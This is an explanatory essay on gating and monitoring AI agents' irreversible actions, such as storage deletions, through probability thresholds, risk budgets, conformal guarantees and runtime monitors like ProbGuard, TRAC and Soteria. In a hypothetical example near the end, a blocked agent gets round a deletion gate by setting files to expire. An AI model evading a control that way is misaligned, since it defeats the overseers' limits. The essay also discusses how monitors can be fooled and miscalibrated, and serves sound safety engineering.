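Suppose the gate's belief is 0.993. If the owner stops 17% of unauthorized deletions, asking her prevents an average harm of 0.17 × 0.007 × 99, or about 0.12, which exceeds the 0.05 penalty for asking. If she stops only 5%, asking prevents about 0.03, which is less than the penalty, and asking would not be worthwhile at any other belief either.

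The burden of a question therefore includes the attention it takes away from later ones. An operator who counts only the owner's time will underestimate that burden and ask too often. If the owner misses a deletion and the operator responds by asking about more of them, she could miss a larger share.

An agent should usually try easier sources of evidence first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for missing information itself or submit a question to a busy person. The best policy is to ask after a certain number of failed searches, and this number rises with the cost the model assigns to submitting a question. In one example, the agent asks at once if the cost is 1.5 or less, after three failures if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. For the storage agent, a search might mean looking up the bucket's owner in an access list.

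### A risk budget for the whole run

A risk budget limits the total risk of a run, which a threshold for each deletion cannot do because small risks add up. Suppose the operator accepts a 1% chance of at least one unauthorized deletion in a run. The gate starts with a budget of 0.01 and subtracts the estimated risk of each deletion it allows (1 minus its belief that the deletion is authorized). If a deletion's risk exceeds the remaining budget, the gate denies it or requests more evidence.

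| Proposed deletion | Belief | Doubt | Decision | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.998 | 0.002 | allow | 0.008 |
| Second | 0.995 | 0.005 | allow | 0.003 |
| Third | 0.996 | 0.004 | deny or ask | 0.003 |
| Fourth | 0.999 | 0.001 | allow | 0.002 |

The gate allows the second deletion but not the third, even though its belief is higher for the third.

This procedure satisfies the run requirement P≥0.99[G(delete → authorized)] by checking the gate's beliefs one at a time, provided those beliefs are correct given everything the gate has observed. The expected number of unauthorized deletions then equals the expected total doubt, which is at most 0.01. The probability of at least one unauthorized deletion cannot exceed that expected number, even if the errors are not independent.

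*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proves this result for agents that create helper agents while they work. The helpers can explore freely in a sandbox, an environment where they can't cause the harm in question, and the gate deducts from the budget only when one of them is about to take an irreversible action. An agent may pass part of its budget to a helper but may not copy it.

The proof requires each charge to cover the risk given the full history, including how the agent selected the request. Suppose a monitor assigns a 1% risk to every request, when half carry no risk and half carry 2%. The monitor is right on average, but if the agent forwards only the risky requests, each one carries 2% and the budget permits twice the intended risk. Wang notes that a learned monitor's score does not by itself meet the condition. The paper's experiments are synthetic, so they provide no evidence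 about how well real gates meet it.

An operator can divide the budget in advance or let the gate allocate it as requests arrive. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves that equal shares give the highest guaranteed probability of a clean run, if each share limits the risk of a step given that all earlier steps succeeded. The advantage is tiny for small budgets. With 20 deletions and a total of 1%, equal shares guarantee 99.005%, while assigning the entire budget to one deletion guarantees 99%. Reserving more of the budget for valuable deletions that are hard to verify therefore barely lowers the guarantee.

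If actions use the budget in the order they arrive, there can be none left for an important deletion at the end. For a model in which the types of action are known, Wang assigns a weight to risk and allows an action only if its benefit justifies its weighted risk. The weight works much like H in the threshold formula, and it rises when the budget is tight. As with other run requirements, the operator must define where a run starts and ends.

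### Rare catastrophes and absolute prohibitions

Expected cost does not distinguish a common small loss from a rare large one if their averages match. Suppose one gate causes a loss of 10 in 10% of runs, and another causes a loss of 1,000 in 0.1% of runs. Both cause an average loss of 1 per run. A tail-risk measure uses only the worst outcomes. The average loss over the worst 1% of runs, known as conditional value at risk, is 10 for the first gate and 100 for the second.

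The plain average is reasonable for a company that runs many tasks and can absorb any single loss. It is the wrong measure if one loss could close the company, because savings on other runs would come too late to compensate.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) combines a tail-risk measure with a shared budget. Before each step, the system samples several possible outcomes and uses rules and a language model to assign each a penalty. It averages the penalties, giving the most weight to the worst outcomes, and compares the result with the run's remaining budget. With Llama3-70B, a 2024 model, the success rate of direct prompt-injection attacks fell from 87.75% to 43.50%, and performance on ordinary tasks rose slightly. These figures compare the complete system with an undefended agent, so they do not isolate the benefit of measuring tail risk.

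Sampling is also a weak way to find rare catastrophes. If a catastrophe has a probability of 0.1%, 20 samples will miss it about 98% of the time, leaving it out of the estimated tail.

Very high thresholds have a similar problem. If an unauthorized deletion costs a million times what an authorized one is worth, the threshold is about 0.999999. It would take about three million clean cases to establish such a rate with 95% statistical confidence. For these deletions an absolute prohibition is more practical:

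G(delete → ¬payroll).

This rule contains no probability, and a gate that can look up the type of bucket can enforce it exactly. Claude Code's auto mode has a similar category, "hard denies", which includes sending code or secrets to outside destinations. According to Anthropic, the classifier is designed never to approve these actions, so a user who wants one must run it personally or leave auto mode. This prohibition is less exact than the payroll rule because the classifier must first recognize that an action belongs to the category.

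Another argument for firm limits does not depend on rarity. Under the cost formula, a large enough benefit can outweigh doubt about permission. If deleting a bucket would save 99 and an unauthorized deletion costs 99, the threshold falls to 0.5, and the gate could delete a colleague's files with only a 50% chance that the deletion is authorized. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) therefore argues that authorization "cannot be only a soft penalty". An agent must not act while authorization is unknown, however useful the action would be, but it may ask.

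This is a sensible constraint, but it does not remove the uncertainty. If "unknown" means anything short of certainty, the gate could never accept an ordinary message from the owner as approval. The operator must still decide what evidence is enough to treat approval as known, either by listing acceptable forms of approval or by setting a minimum degree of belief that stays fixed however large the benefit of acting.

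### Measuring calibration

A threshold of 0.99 produces the intended trade-off only if the gate's beliefs are calibrated, so that about 99% of the deletions given a belief of 0.99 are authorized. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. One sorts past cases into bins by belief and computes

Σ (cases in the bin / all cases) × |share authorized in the bin − average belief in the bin|.

A gate can have a low overall calibration error and still be overconfident just above its threshold. Suppose it assigns a belief of 0.90 to 950 deletions and 0.995 to another 50, and 90% of each group are authorized. The calibration error is 0.05 × 0.095, which is less than half a percentage point. But at a threshold of 0.99, the gate allows only the group of 50, five of which are unauthorized. Using the values above, the 45 authorized deletions gain 45 and the five unauthorized ones lose 495. An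 operator should therefore check the share of authorized deletions just above the threshold as well as the overall error.

Calibration alone does not make beliefs useful either. If 98% of proposed deletions are authorized, a gate that always reports 0.98 is perfectly calibrated, yet with a threshold of 0.99 it denies everything. The Brier score and the logarithmic score also reward beliefs that separate authorized actions from unauthorized ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the belief and the outcome, which is 1 if the action was authorized and 0 if it was not. The logarithmic score is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The logarithmic score is more informative for high thresholds. When a deletion turns out to be unauthorized, raising the belief from 0.99 to 0.9999 increases the Brier penalty only from 0.98 to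 1.00, but doubles the logarithmic penalty from 4.6 to 9.2.

Some ways of producing beliefs give too few distinct values for a high threshold. Derner sampled ten answers from each model, and depending on the configuration, 74% to 98% of the instructions got ten identical answers. A gate that used only these votes therefore depended almost entirely on the fitted value for how much to trust a unanimous vote. In two of the six configurations, that value fell just below the threshold, and the gate never executed a clear instruction. Adding the models' graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk avoided this.

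The storage agent's gate would have the same problem. With Laplace smoothing and a constant of 1, ten "authorized" votes give a belief of 11/12, or 0.917. The belief would reach 0.99 only if the constant were about 0.1 or less, so the choice of constant would determine the outcome in every case.

### How well calibrated language models are

Language models tend to be overconfident, most of all on hard tasks. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but their accuracy was 79%. On the hardest version of a lifespan-prediction task, their stated confidence was 34.2% when the true probability was 9.6%. On easy questions they were often underconfident. Reasoning models were better calibrated than chat models on the lifespan task, with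 an error of 0.037 compared with 0.150.

Newer models are also overconfident about long tasks. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing tasks in a computer terminal before they started, and all of them overestimated it, by 13 to 41 percentage points. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. It was highly overconfident, but its estimates were still informative. When a problem it solved was compared with one it didn't, the solved problem had the higher estimate about 71% of the time.

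If a score ranks cases well but has the wrong scale, an operator can correct it by fitting a formula that maps past scores to observed frequencies. The operator should do this before the cost calculation. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions to accept or decline paid tasks were roughly rational given the success probabilities they reported, so a model that makes a poor decision may be reasoning correctly from a wrong probability.

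For agents, the correction may have to depend on how far the task has progressed. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the task. A gate calibrated mostly on early deletions could therefore be overconfident about later ones.

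All five studies concern a model's confidence in its own answers or success, not its confidence that a person has authorized an action. A model that judges its own mathematics well may still misread an owner's message.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction sets a threshold that holds at a chosen rate even if the underlying scores are badly calibrated. It starts with n past cases for which the truth is known. Each gets a score that measures how far the prediction was from the truth. To cover at least a share 1 − α of new cases, one sorts the scores and takes the one at position

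(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

With n = 99 cases and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, and a new case scores at or below it with probability at least 95%. If α is below 1/(n + 1), the required position is past the end of the list of scores, so the method gives no useful threshold. Setting α = 0.001 therefore requires at least 999 cases.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the old cases and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. It is also an average over many calibration sets and new cases. As *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, an exact guarantee for each kind of case is generally impossible with finite data. A 99% conformal guarantee is therefore not the same as a belief of 0.99 about the particular deletion the gate is checking.

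Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, use a variant called conformal risk control for agents that operate a phone. A trained model gives each proposed action a risk score, and the gate executes actions with a score up to τ. The operator chooses a harm budget α, and the method picks the largest τ for which

(harmful calibration actions with a score up to τ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 labeled actions and a budget of 1%, at most nine harmful ones may pass.

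The formula guarantees that, on average, at most 1% of proposed actions are both executed and harmful. This is weaker than the guarantee Feng and colleagues describe, that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average, because proposed actions include those the gate blocks. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, the gate executes 1,000, and 100 of these are harmful. That is 1% of proposals, which meets the budget, but 10% of executed actions.

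A single budget can also hide a high violation rate in a dangerous category. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, studied attacks that change one argument of a tool call, such as the recipient of a payment. Arguments that specify a target made up about 12% of all arguments, so an overall budget of 1% could permit violations in about 8% of them. In one test with a 10% overall budget, the overall violation rate was 2.9%, but every attack on a target argument got through.

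The proposed remedy is a separate threshold for each type of argument. With a 1% budget for targets, violations fell to between 0% and 0.3% across six models, but usefulness was only 9.4% to 14.9%. These results rely on a diagnostic score that uses the attacker's text, which a real gate would not have. For credentials, the calibration data contained at most 22 examples, far too few to certify a 1% budget, so the method pools rare types. An operator who wants a separate guarantee for payroll deletions would face the same shortage.

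Exchangeability is hard to defend for the steps of one run, because each depends on the steps before it. Feng and colleagues keep steps from the same run together when they split the data, and reweight the calibration cases when the mix of apps changes. Another option is to treat the whole run as one case. *Signal temporal logic control synthesis among uncontrollable dynamic agents with conformal prediction* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for machines that move among people or vehicles they cannot control. Signal temporal logic is similar to LTL but handles numerical measurements and time limits. The method uses recorded trajectories to compute a region that contains the entire future movement of those people or vehicles with probability at least 1 − δ. It then plans actions that satisfy the formula for every movement in the region, so the run satisfies it with at least the same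 probability.

This is a run requirement with a conformal guarantee. Yu and colleagues illustrated it on temperature control and robot motion, but the method assumes that the others do not react to the machine. This assumption fails for approvals, because owners answer the agent's messages and may pay less attention as the messages accumulate.

*Thesis Proposal* (Mao, 2026) is closer to language-model agents. It suggests searching for temporal-logic patterns in an agent's confidence, such as confidence that stays above 0.6 during every early retrieval step, and using them to warn of failure. Mao has not yet tested this on tool-using agents.

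Conformal rules also do not account for how serious each error is. In Derner's household tests, a conformal rule had an average loss of 0.40, compared with 0.28 for the gate that weighted errors by seriousness. In the new robot settings, the two were practically equal, at 0.053 and 0.052, so the gate's advantage did not carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

### The case against numerical thresholds

Nobody knows that an unauthorized deletion does exactly 99 times as much harm as an authorized one does good. Derner says the costs in *CATWAY* "state a preference rather than an estimate". Yet the resulting threshold, 0.99, looks like a measurement. A reader of an audit log may take "belief 0.993, threshold 0.990, allowed" as proof that the decision was careful, even though both numbers rest on guesses. An operator who finds the gate inconvenient can also lower the assumed harm until the gate allows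 more actions.

The usual reply is that any fixed rule, such as "delete after one approval click", also implies a threshold. With the earlier figures for clicks, if 1% of proposed deletions are bad, the belief that a deletion is authorized is about 99.1% after a click. Allowing it then makes sense only if an unauthorized deletion does at most about 111 times as much harm as an authorized one does good. If 10% of proposals are bad, the limit falls to about 10 times. The same rule therefore implies a different limit on harm when the share of bad proposals changes, without anyone deciding on it. Writing down the assumed harms and benefits at least lets others dispute them.

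The reply has limits. A fixed rule may allow one deletion at a belief of 0.95 and deny another at 0.97, in which case no single threshold describes it. Some rules also exist for reasons other than preventing loss. A company may require the owner's consent because the files are hers, even if deleting them would harm nobody. And even if a fixed rule does imply a threshold, that doesn't show that the operator chose the right one.

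Calculating the threshold for a range of harm-to-benefit ratios can limit the false precision. If the harm could be 30 to 300 times the benefit, the threshold lies between 0.968 and 0.997. Leaving aside the option of asking, the gate should allow deletions whose probability of approval is above that range and deny those below it, whichever ratio is right. The exact ratio matters only for deletions in between. Because Derner's gate keeps its probabilities separate from the estimates of harm and benefit, an operator can repeat this check with new estimates without retraining anything.

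## Enforcing the requirement while the agent runs

A gate can stop a run just before it breaks an approval rule. It cannot stop a run just before it breaks a requirement that 99% of runs obey the rule, because no single run breaks that requirement. The requirement also doesn't specify which deletions to block. The agent could meet it with a gate nobody would want, which checks nothing in one randomly chosen run out of every 100 and blocks every unauthorized deletion in the others.

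A gate therefore enforces a substitute condition that is either true or false at each step. The condition can be a threshold on the current estimated probability that the deletion is authorized, or on the predicted probability that the run will stay within the rule from here on. Only the second requires predicting what the agent and the owner will do next, since the deletion is already either authorized or not.

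A prediction made before the agent proposes an action is of little use for approval rules. In the chain solved by hand, the probability that no unauthorized deletion follows is 0.965 while the agent is working and 0.979 while it waits for an answer. A monitor with a threshold of 0.97 would halt every run at the start. With a threshold of 0.96, it would never intervene, and 3.5% of runs would still contain an unauthorized deletion. The deletion happens in a single step, with no earlier drop in the prediction, so the prediction has to take the proposed action into account. Such early predictions are more useful when risk builds up over several steps, as when a robot leaves a kitchen with the stove on.

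### Combining belief with prediction

Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, combine the two numbers for machines that measure their own state imperfectly. Before the machine runs, a model checker calculates the lowest probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps, for every state and every next action. The results go into a table. While the machine runs, the monitor weights them by its belief in each state:

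predicted safety of action a = Σ belief(s) × safety(s, a).

Suppose the storage gate's belief in authorization is 0.957, as it was after the fresh signal in the earlier example. If the deletion is authorized, the next ten steps will contain no unauthorized deletion with probability 0.99. If it is not, the probability is 0.60. The predicted safety is then

0.957 × 0.99 + 0.043 × 0.60 = 0.973.

This applies if the agent's next action is harmless, such as inspecting the bucket. If the next action is the deletion itself, the 0.60 becomes 0 and the total falls to 0.947. With a threshold of 0.95, the belief requirement would allow this deletion, but the combined prediction would block it because it also includes the risk of later steps. A monitor that used only the most likely state would treat the deletion as authorized and report 0.99.

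Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the combined estimate does not overstate safety on average, under three assumptions. The table must not overstate safety in any state, the beliefs must be calibrated, and the machine's safety must not depend on the monitor's estimate given the true state. The third assumption is reasonable for a monitor that only displays a number, but a monitor that intervenes when its estimate is low can violate it.

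The test used two simulated water tanks, and the monitor predicted whether a tank would run empty or overflow within ten steps. Filling the table took about 24 hours for 51,005 starting states. In 74 of 500 trials, a tank ran empty or overflowed. The belief-weighted estimate had a calibration error of 0.0025, compared with 0.0157 for one based on a single best guess of the water levels. It also separated safe from unsafe moments nearly as well as a monitor that had the true levels. The simulation's sensor error was known, which made calibrated beliefs much easier to obtain than they would be for approvals.

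### What a single run can show

An ordinary LTL monitor uses only the log of one run. It returns "inconclusive" for as long as the agent follows the withdrawal rule and "false" at the first deletion that breaks it. For a formula such as "the agent always eventually sends another report", it can only return "inconclusive". *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) cites a count in which 43 of 97 formulas from a collection of common specifications were of this kind.

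Fischer's monitor gives a true-or-false verdict with a confidence score instead. It assumes that the run comes from a finite Markov chain with observable states, and that every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min, a known minimum. The monitor builds the chain that makes the observed run most likely, which contains only the states and transitions that have occurred so far. Once the agent revisits a state, the formula has probability 0 or 1 in this chain, and that gives the verdict.

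The verdict can be wrong if the agent can leave the group of states in which it has been circulating and simply hasn't done so yet. The score is therefore a likelihood ratio. It compares the probability of the observed run under the monitor's chain with its probability under the best chain in which the verdict might be wrong. The ratio is at least

(1 / (1 − p_min))^m,

where m is the number of times the run has left the least-visited state in the group.

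If p_min is 0.01, the score reaches 20 after 299 departures from the least-visited state. The same arithmetic gives the 299 clean runs needed to rule out a 1% violation rate. A score of 20 does not mean the verdict has a 95% probability of being correct, because calculating that probability would require a prior probability for each possible chain. Rare situations keep the score low. If the storage agent has handled only three revocations, the score is 1.03, however many ordinary tasks it has completed.

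The need for a known minimum transition probability is the main obstacle for agents built on language models, which can give many unlikely actions a tiny probability. If the minimum is one in a million, a million visits to every state produce a score of only 2.7. The monitor also has to observe the states, so it can check the withdrawal rule but not the authorization rule. Fischer mentions related monitors that restart a system until a run satisfies the formula, but restarting cannot restore a deleted bucket.

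### Probabilistic shields

A shield removes unsafe actions from an agent's options before the agent chooses. Shields come from reinforcement learning, where they block dangerous actions while a system learns by trial and error. A probabilistic shield uses a Markov decision process to calculate, for each available action, the probability that the agent will stay within the rule if it takes that action and then makes the safest possible choices. The shield blocks actions for which this probability is too low.

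A fixed threshold can leave the agent with no permitted action. If the only two actions have safety probabilities of 0.90 and 0.80, a threshold of 0.95 blocks both. Some shields therefore compare each action with the safest one available, which would let the agent take the 0.90 action here.

For an approval rule, the shield's calculation reduces to the belief requirement. After any action other than a deletion, the safest choice is never to delete anything, so the probability of obeying the rule is 1. After a deletion, that probability equals the belief that the deletion was authorized. In the example above, the shield would therefore use 0.957 rather than 0.947, because 0.957 is the probability if the agent takes no further risks. Using this figure is sensible if the shield stays in place and can block later deletions. The result then depends only on how owners behave and how reliable their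 approvals are, not on the agent's habits.

### ProbGuard

ProbGuard, by contrast, predicts what the agent will do if nobody intervenes. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) describe it as extending shielding to agents whose behavior has to be learned from data. A developer first chooses a few predicates, which are yes-or-no tests of the situation. For a household robot, they might be "the stove is on", "the robot is in the kitchen" and "more than ten minutes have passed". Each combination of answers is a state, and the developer rules out impossible states and transitions.

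ProbGuard then estimates a Markov chain from recorded runs, normally with Laplace smoothing. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, so that transition has a probability of about 17%. At each step, ProbGuard finds the current state and uses PRISM to evaluate the query

P=?[G ¬unsafe],

the probability that the run never reaches an unsafe state. If the result is below a threshold θ, ProbGuard intervenes. It can halt the agent, or it can add a warning to the agent's prompt with the rule, the current state and the risky transition. Since the chain doesn't change during a run, ProbGuard can calculate the probabilities in advance, and a lookup takes less than 50 milliseconds for chains of up to 32 states.

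Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on household tasks in a simulator. The results were as follows, with the last column added for comparison.

| Intervention | Unsafe | Completed | Neither | Unsafe if halted at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | 0% | – |
| Halt below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 21.9% | 31.7% |
| Halt below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 37.5% | 25.4% |
| Halt below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 74.5% | 10.4% |
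| Halt below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 87.0% | 5.3% |
| Re-prompt below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 38.2% | – |

Without a monitor, the unsafe and completed shares add up to 100%, so every task seems to have been counted as one or the other. If so, the strictest setting halted 87% of tasks. Halting the same share at random would have left 5.3% of tasks unsafe, and ProbGuard cut that by about half by choosing which tasks to halt. At a threshold of 0.3, it did only slightly better than random halting.

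Re-prompting balanced safety and task completion much better, removing about two thirds of the unsafe outcomes while keeping 80% of the completed tasks. But the agent could ignore the warning, and one task in seven still ended unsafely. For an irreversible deletion, the warning would have to supplement a gate that can block the action.

The household agent used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Current models would probably cause fewer unsafe outcomes even without ProbGuard, and they would need new chains. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also learned a separate chain for each task from 30 runs of that task, so the results don't show how well ProbGuard would work on a new task.

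The driving tests used Apollo, an autonomous driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation in the seven test scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms in safe runs. The warnings came as much as 15.8 seconds ahead, but less than a second ahead in three scenarios. One came 0.01 seconds before the violation, less than the 0.1 seconds the calculation takes.

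Higher thresholds gave earlier warnings, up to 38.7 seconds ahead, but the false-alarm rate rose to 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. At 0.7 the alarm sounded in every safe run, so it could not distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones. In a left-turn scenario chosen to be difficult, the learned chain gave a slow-moving car a 47% risk of collision even when no vehicle with priority was ahead of it. The predicted safety was therefore 53%, so a threshold of 0.7 would trigger an alarm every time the car was in that state.

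Thirty runs are also too few to give a threshold a precise meaning. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that estimating the probability within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence would take 185 to 1,016 runs for the driving chains. A stronger guarantee for the household chains would need at least 530. The figure of 185 matches Hoeffding's bound, which gives a margin of about 25 percentage points for 30 runs. A threshold of 0.9 therefore does not establish that 90% of the runs that continue will be safe, and ProbGuard's thresholds are best understood as settings to tune by experiment.

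### TRAC

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, predict violations by sampling the agent's next actions instead of learning a chain. Their software, TRAC, uses a language model to label each step with the propositions that are true. It then applies progression, which rewrites the LTL formula after each step into a formula for the rest of the run. With the first-approval rule, (¬delete) W approve, a step with neither a deletion nor an approval leaves the formula unchanged, an approval turns it into "true", and a deletion before approval turns it into "false".

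In three simulated environments, this division of labor let TRAC, with a small labeling model, match or beat much larger language models that judged the whole log. In a separate test, smaller models began to make mistakes when two relevant events were about ten steps apart. The strongest models tested, from 2025, could handle simple patterns over long gaps but became less accurate with complex patterns. The comparison with judges slightly favors TRAC, because the answer key came from running TRAC with perfect labels. If a formula misstated the English rule, the answer key contained the same mistake.

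TRAC's verdicts are provably correct if the labels are correct. The labeling models were 98% to 99% accurate in a simulated science laboratory but only 77% to 79% accurate in a package-delivery task. All six models had nearly the same accuracy on deliveries, so a stronger model would not have helped. To label approvals, a model would also have to interpret ambiguous messages.

To predict a violation, TRAC samples several versions of the agent's next three steps and counts how many break the rule. If the share is too high, it intervenes in one of three ways:

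- It samples five alternative actions and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds the unmet part of the rule to the agent's prompt.
- It takes the next action from a copy of the model whose only instruction is to follow the rules.

In 40 runs of each configuration, TRAC reduced violations for every model and environment with at least one of these methods, without a significant loss in task performance. No single method worked best everywhere, so an operator would have to test them on their own agent. TRAC executes the replacement action without a final check, so violations can still occur.

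The samples come from the actual agent with its full history, so the prediction doesn't need the Markov condition. But TRAC leaves out the environment's replies within the three sampled steps. If the storage agent's next steps are to ask the owner, wait for an answer and delete the bucket, the sample contains no real answer. The agent may delete the bucket without an answer, which TRAC would count as a violation, or write its next steps as if the owner had agreed. Either way, the prediction doesn't reflect what would happen after a real reply.

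### Enforcement without probabilities

Two systems from 2026 enforce rules without a probability threshold. In ProbGuard's household tests, halting the agent leaves tasks unfinished, and a stricter monitor leaves more of them unfinished. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. Before Soteria's agent calls any tool, a language model writes a plan as a graph of steps and conditions. A program verifier checks that every path through the plan follows the rules and that the plan cannot get stuck. If the check fails, the model can revise the plan up to eight times. During the run, a monitor blocks any tool call that would break a rule, and the agent can consult the plan for another way to finish the task.

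On 207 tasks with four models, Soteria's agents broke none of the formal rules. With the other methods, at most 93% of the tasks in any set were free of violations, whether or not the agent completed them. Claude Opus 4.6 with Soteria completed 88% of airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative, and 90.4% of retail tasks, compared with 46.5%. On a third set of longer tasks, the four models with Soteria completed only 9% to 19% without a violation, although the other methods mostly did worse.

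He and colleagues also added Soteria's components one at a time on the airline tasks. "Conforming" is the share of tasks with no violation, and "successful" is the share the agent completed with no violation.

| Components | GPT-5.4 mini: conforming | GPT-5.4 mini: successful | Gemini 3 Flash: conforming | Gemini 3 Flash: successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| Plan and verifier | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
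| Reusable sub-plans added | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| Monitor added | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

Verifying the plan did little to improve conformance by itself, because the agent was free to depart from the plan. Most of the improvement came from the monitor. The score of 100% is expected, as with Agent-C, and it is more informative that blocking calls did not reduce the number of completed tasks. With Gemini, the agent completed 62% of tasks both with and without the monitor, but more than a third of the tasks completed without the monitor contained a violation.

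Planning also helps enforce rules about what must happen later. A gate can block a deletion that has no approval, but it cannot make the agent send the owner a report afterwards. Soteria's verifier can reject a plan that doesn't include the report. The extra planning made conversations more expensive, at about 12 cents per airline task with GPT-5.4 mini, compared with 3 cents for the unprotected agent. On the longer tasks, which needed only one plan, Soteria was often cheaper than the unprotected agent.

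The perfect score applies only to the formal rules, which He and colleagues corrected and extended while auditing the results. On new tasks, a missing rule could let a violation pass unnoticed. Like Agent-C's rules, Soteria's cover a customer's consent only if a tool call records it.

The second system, ContrAgent, uses contracts that separate what the agent must do (the guarantee) from what its surroundings must provide (the assumption). *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* gives an example in which the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorization information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. ContrAgent blocks any call that would permanently break either part. On four benchmarks, ContrAgent was competitive with language-model judges and other safeguards, and its checks were orders of magnitude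 faster.

For the storage agent, one could write the contract as

- assumption: G(standing → authorized)
- guarantee: G(delete → standing).

If the assumption and the guarantee both hold throughout a run, every deletion is authorized. ContrAgent can enforce the guarantee exactly, because the log shows whether it holds. It cannot check the assumption that standing approvals are genuine, because its predicates are deterministic tests of what the software records. But the operator can estimate how often the assumption holds. If standing approvals are genuine throughout 99% of runs and the gate enforces the guarantee in all of them, at least 99% of runs contain no unauthorized deletion. The operator can therefore meet a run requirement without enforcing it directly, as long as the 99% was measured with the gate in place.

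### How intervening changes the agent's behavior

ProbGuard learns its chain from runs without a monitor but uses it in runs where the monitor intervenes, so the learned probabilities may not apply. The third assumption of Cleaveland and colleagues has the same problem. Their proof still holds if an intervention never makes the agent less safe, in any state, than the table predicts. The estimate of safety is then at worst too low, which is harmless. But if a blocked agent tries a more dangerous route, the estimate can be too high.

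Halting runs can bias the chain when it is updated from new logs. The impatient storage agent deletes without asking 25% of the time after an unanswered request. Suppose a monitor therefore halts every run at that point, so the next 100 visits to this state contain no deletions. If the log records each halt as an ordinary end of the run, a smoothed estimate from these visits gives a deletion probability of only about 1%. The monitor would then stop intervening, and the agent would again delete without asking in a quarter of cases. Combining the halted visits with 100 later ones without intervention would give about 13%, about half the true figure.

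The operator can avoid this by recording the intervention as a separate choice, which turns the chain into a Markov decision process. The operator then estimates what the agent does when left alone using only the steps where the monitor didn't intervene, and the estimate stays at 25%. But if the monitor always halts the agent after an unanswered request, the operator gets no new evidence about what the agent would do next, and the 25% may be badly out of date after an update to the underlying model. The operator could let some runs continue in a copy of the storage system, where a deletion does no harm. This works if the agent behaves the same way in the copy as in the real system.

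Re-prompting raises a different problem, because the run continues after the intervention. Suppose a warning reduces the impatient agent's rate of deleting without asking from 25% to 5%. A chain with no record of the warning still uses 25%, so the monitor keeps warning an agent that is now much safer. Adding "has received a warning" to the state would allow separate estimates, but learning them takes many runs with warnings. If repeated warnings lose their effect, the state also needs to include how many the agent has received. TRAC has less of this problem because its samples come from the agent with the warning already in its prompt, although they extend only three steps ahead.

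Re-estimation cannot correct for behavior that the predicates leave out. Suppose a gate blocks the storage agent's deletions, and the agent sets the files to expire the next day instead. If no predicate covers expiry dates, the log will contain fewer violations than before, and a chain learned from it will show an improvement, however many runs the operator collects. Someone has to notice the workaround and add it to the rule.

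Each new estimate can also change how often the monitor intervenes, which changes the behavior again. For example, if the gate sends the owner more approval requests, her error rate may rise above the one in the model. An operator who needs a figure for the whole system should therefore test complete runs with the gate and the monitor switched on, so that the resulting percentage includes the agent's reactions to both. That percentage applies only to the thresholds and prompts used in the test, so changing a threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 requires new runs.
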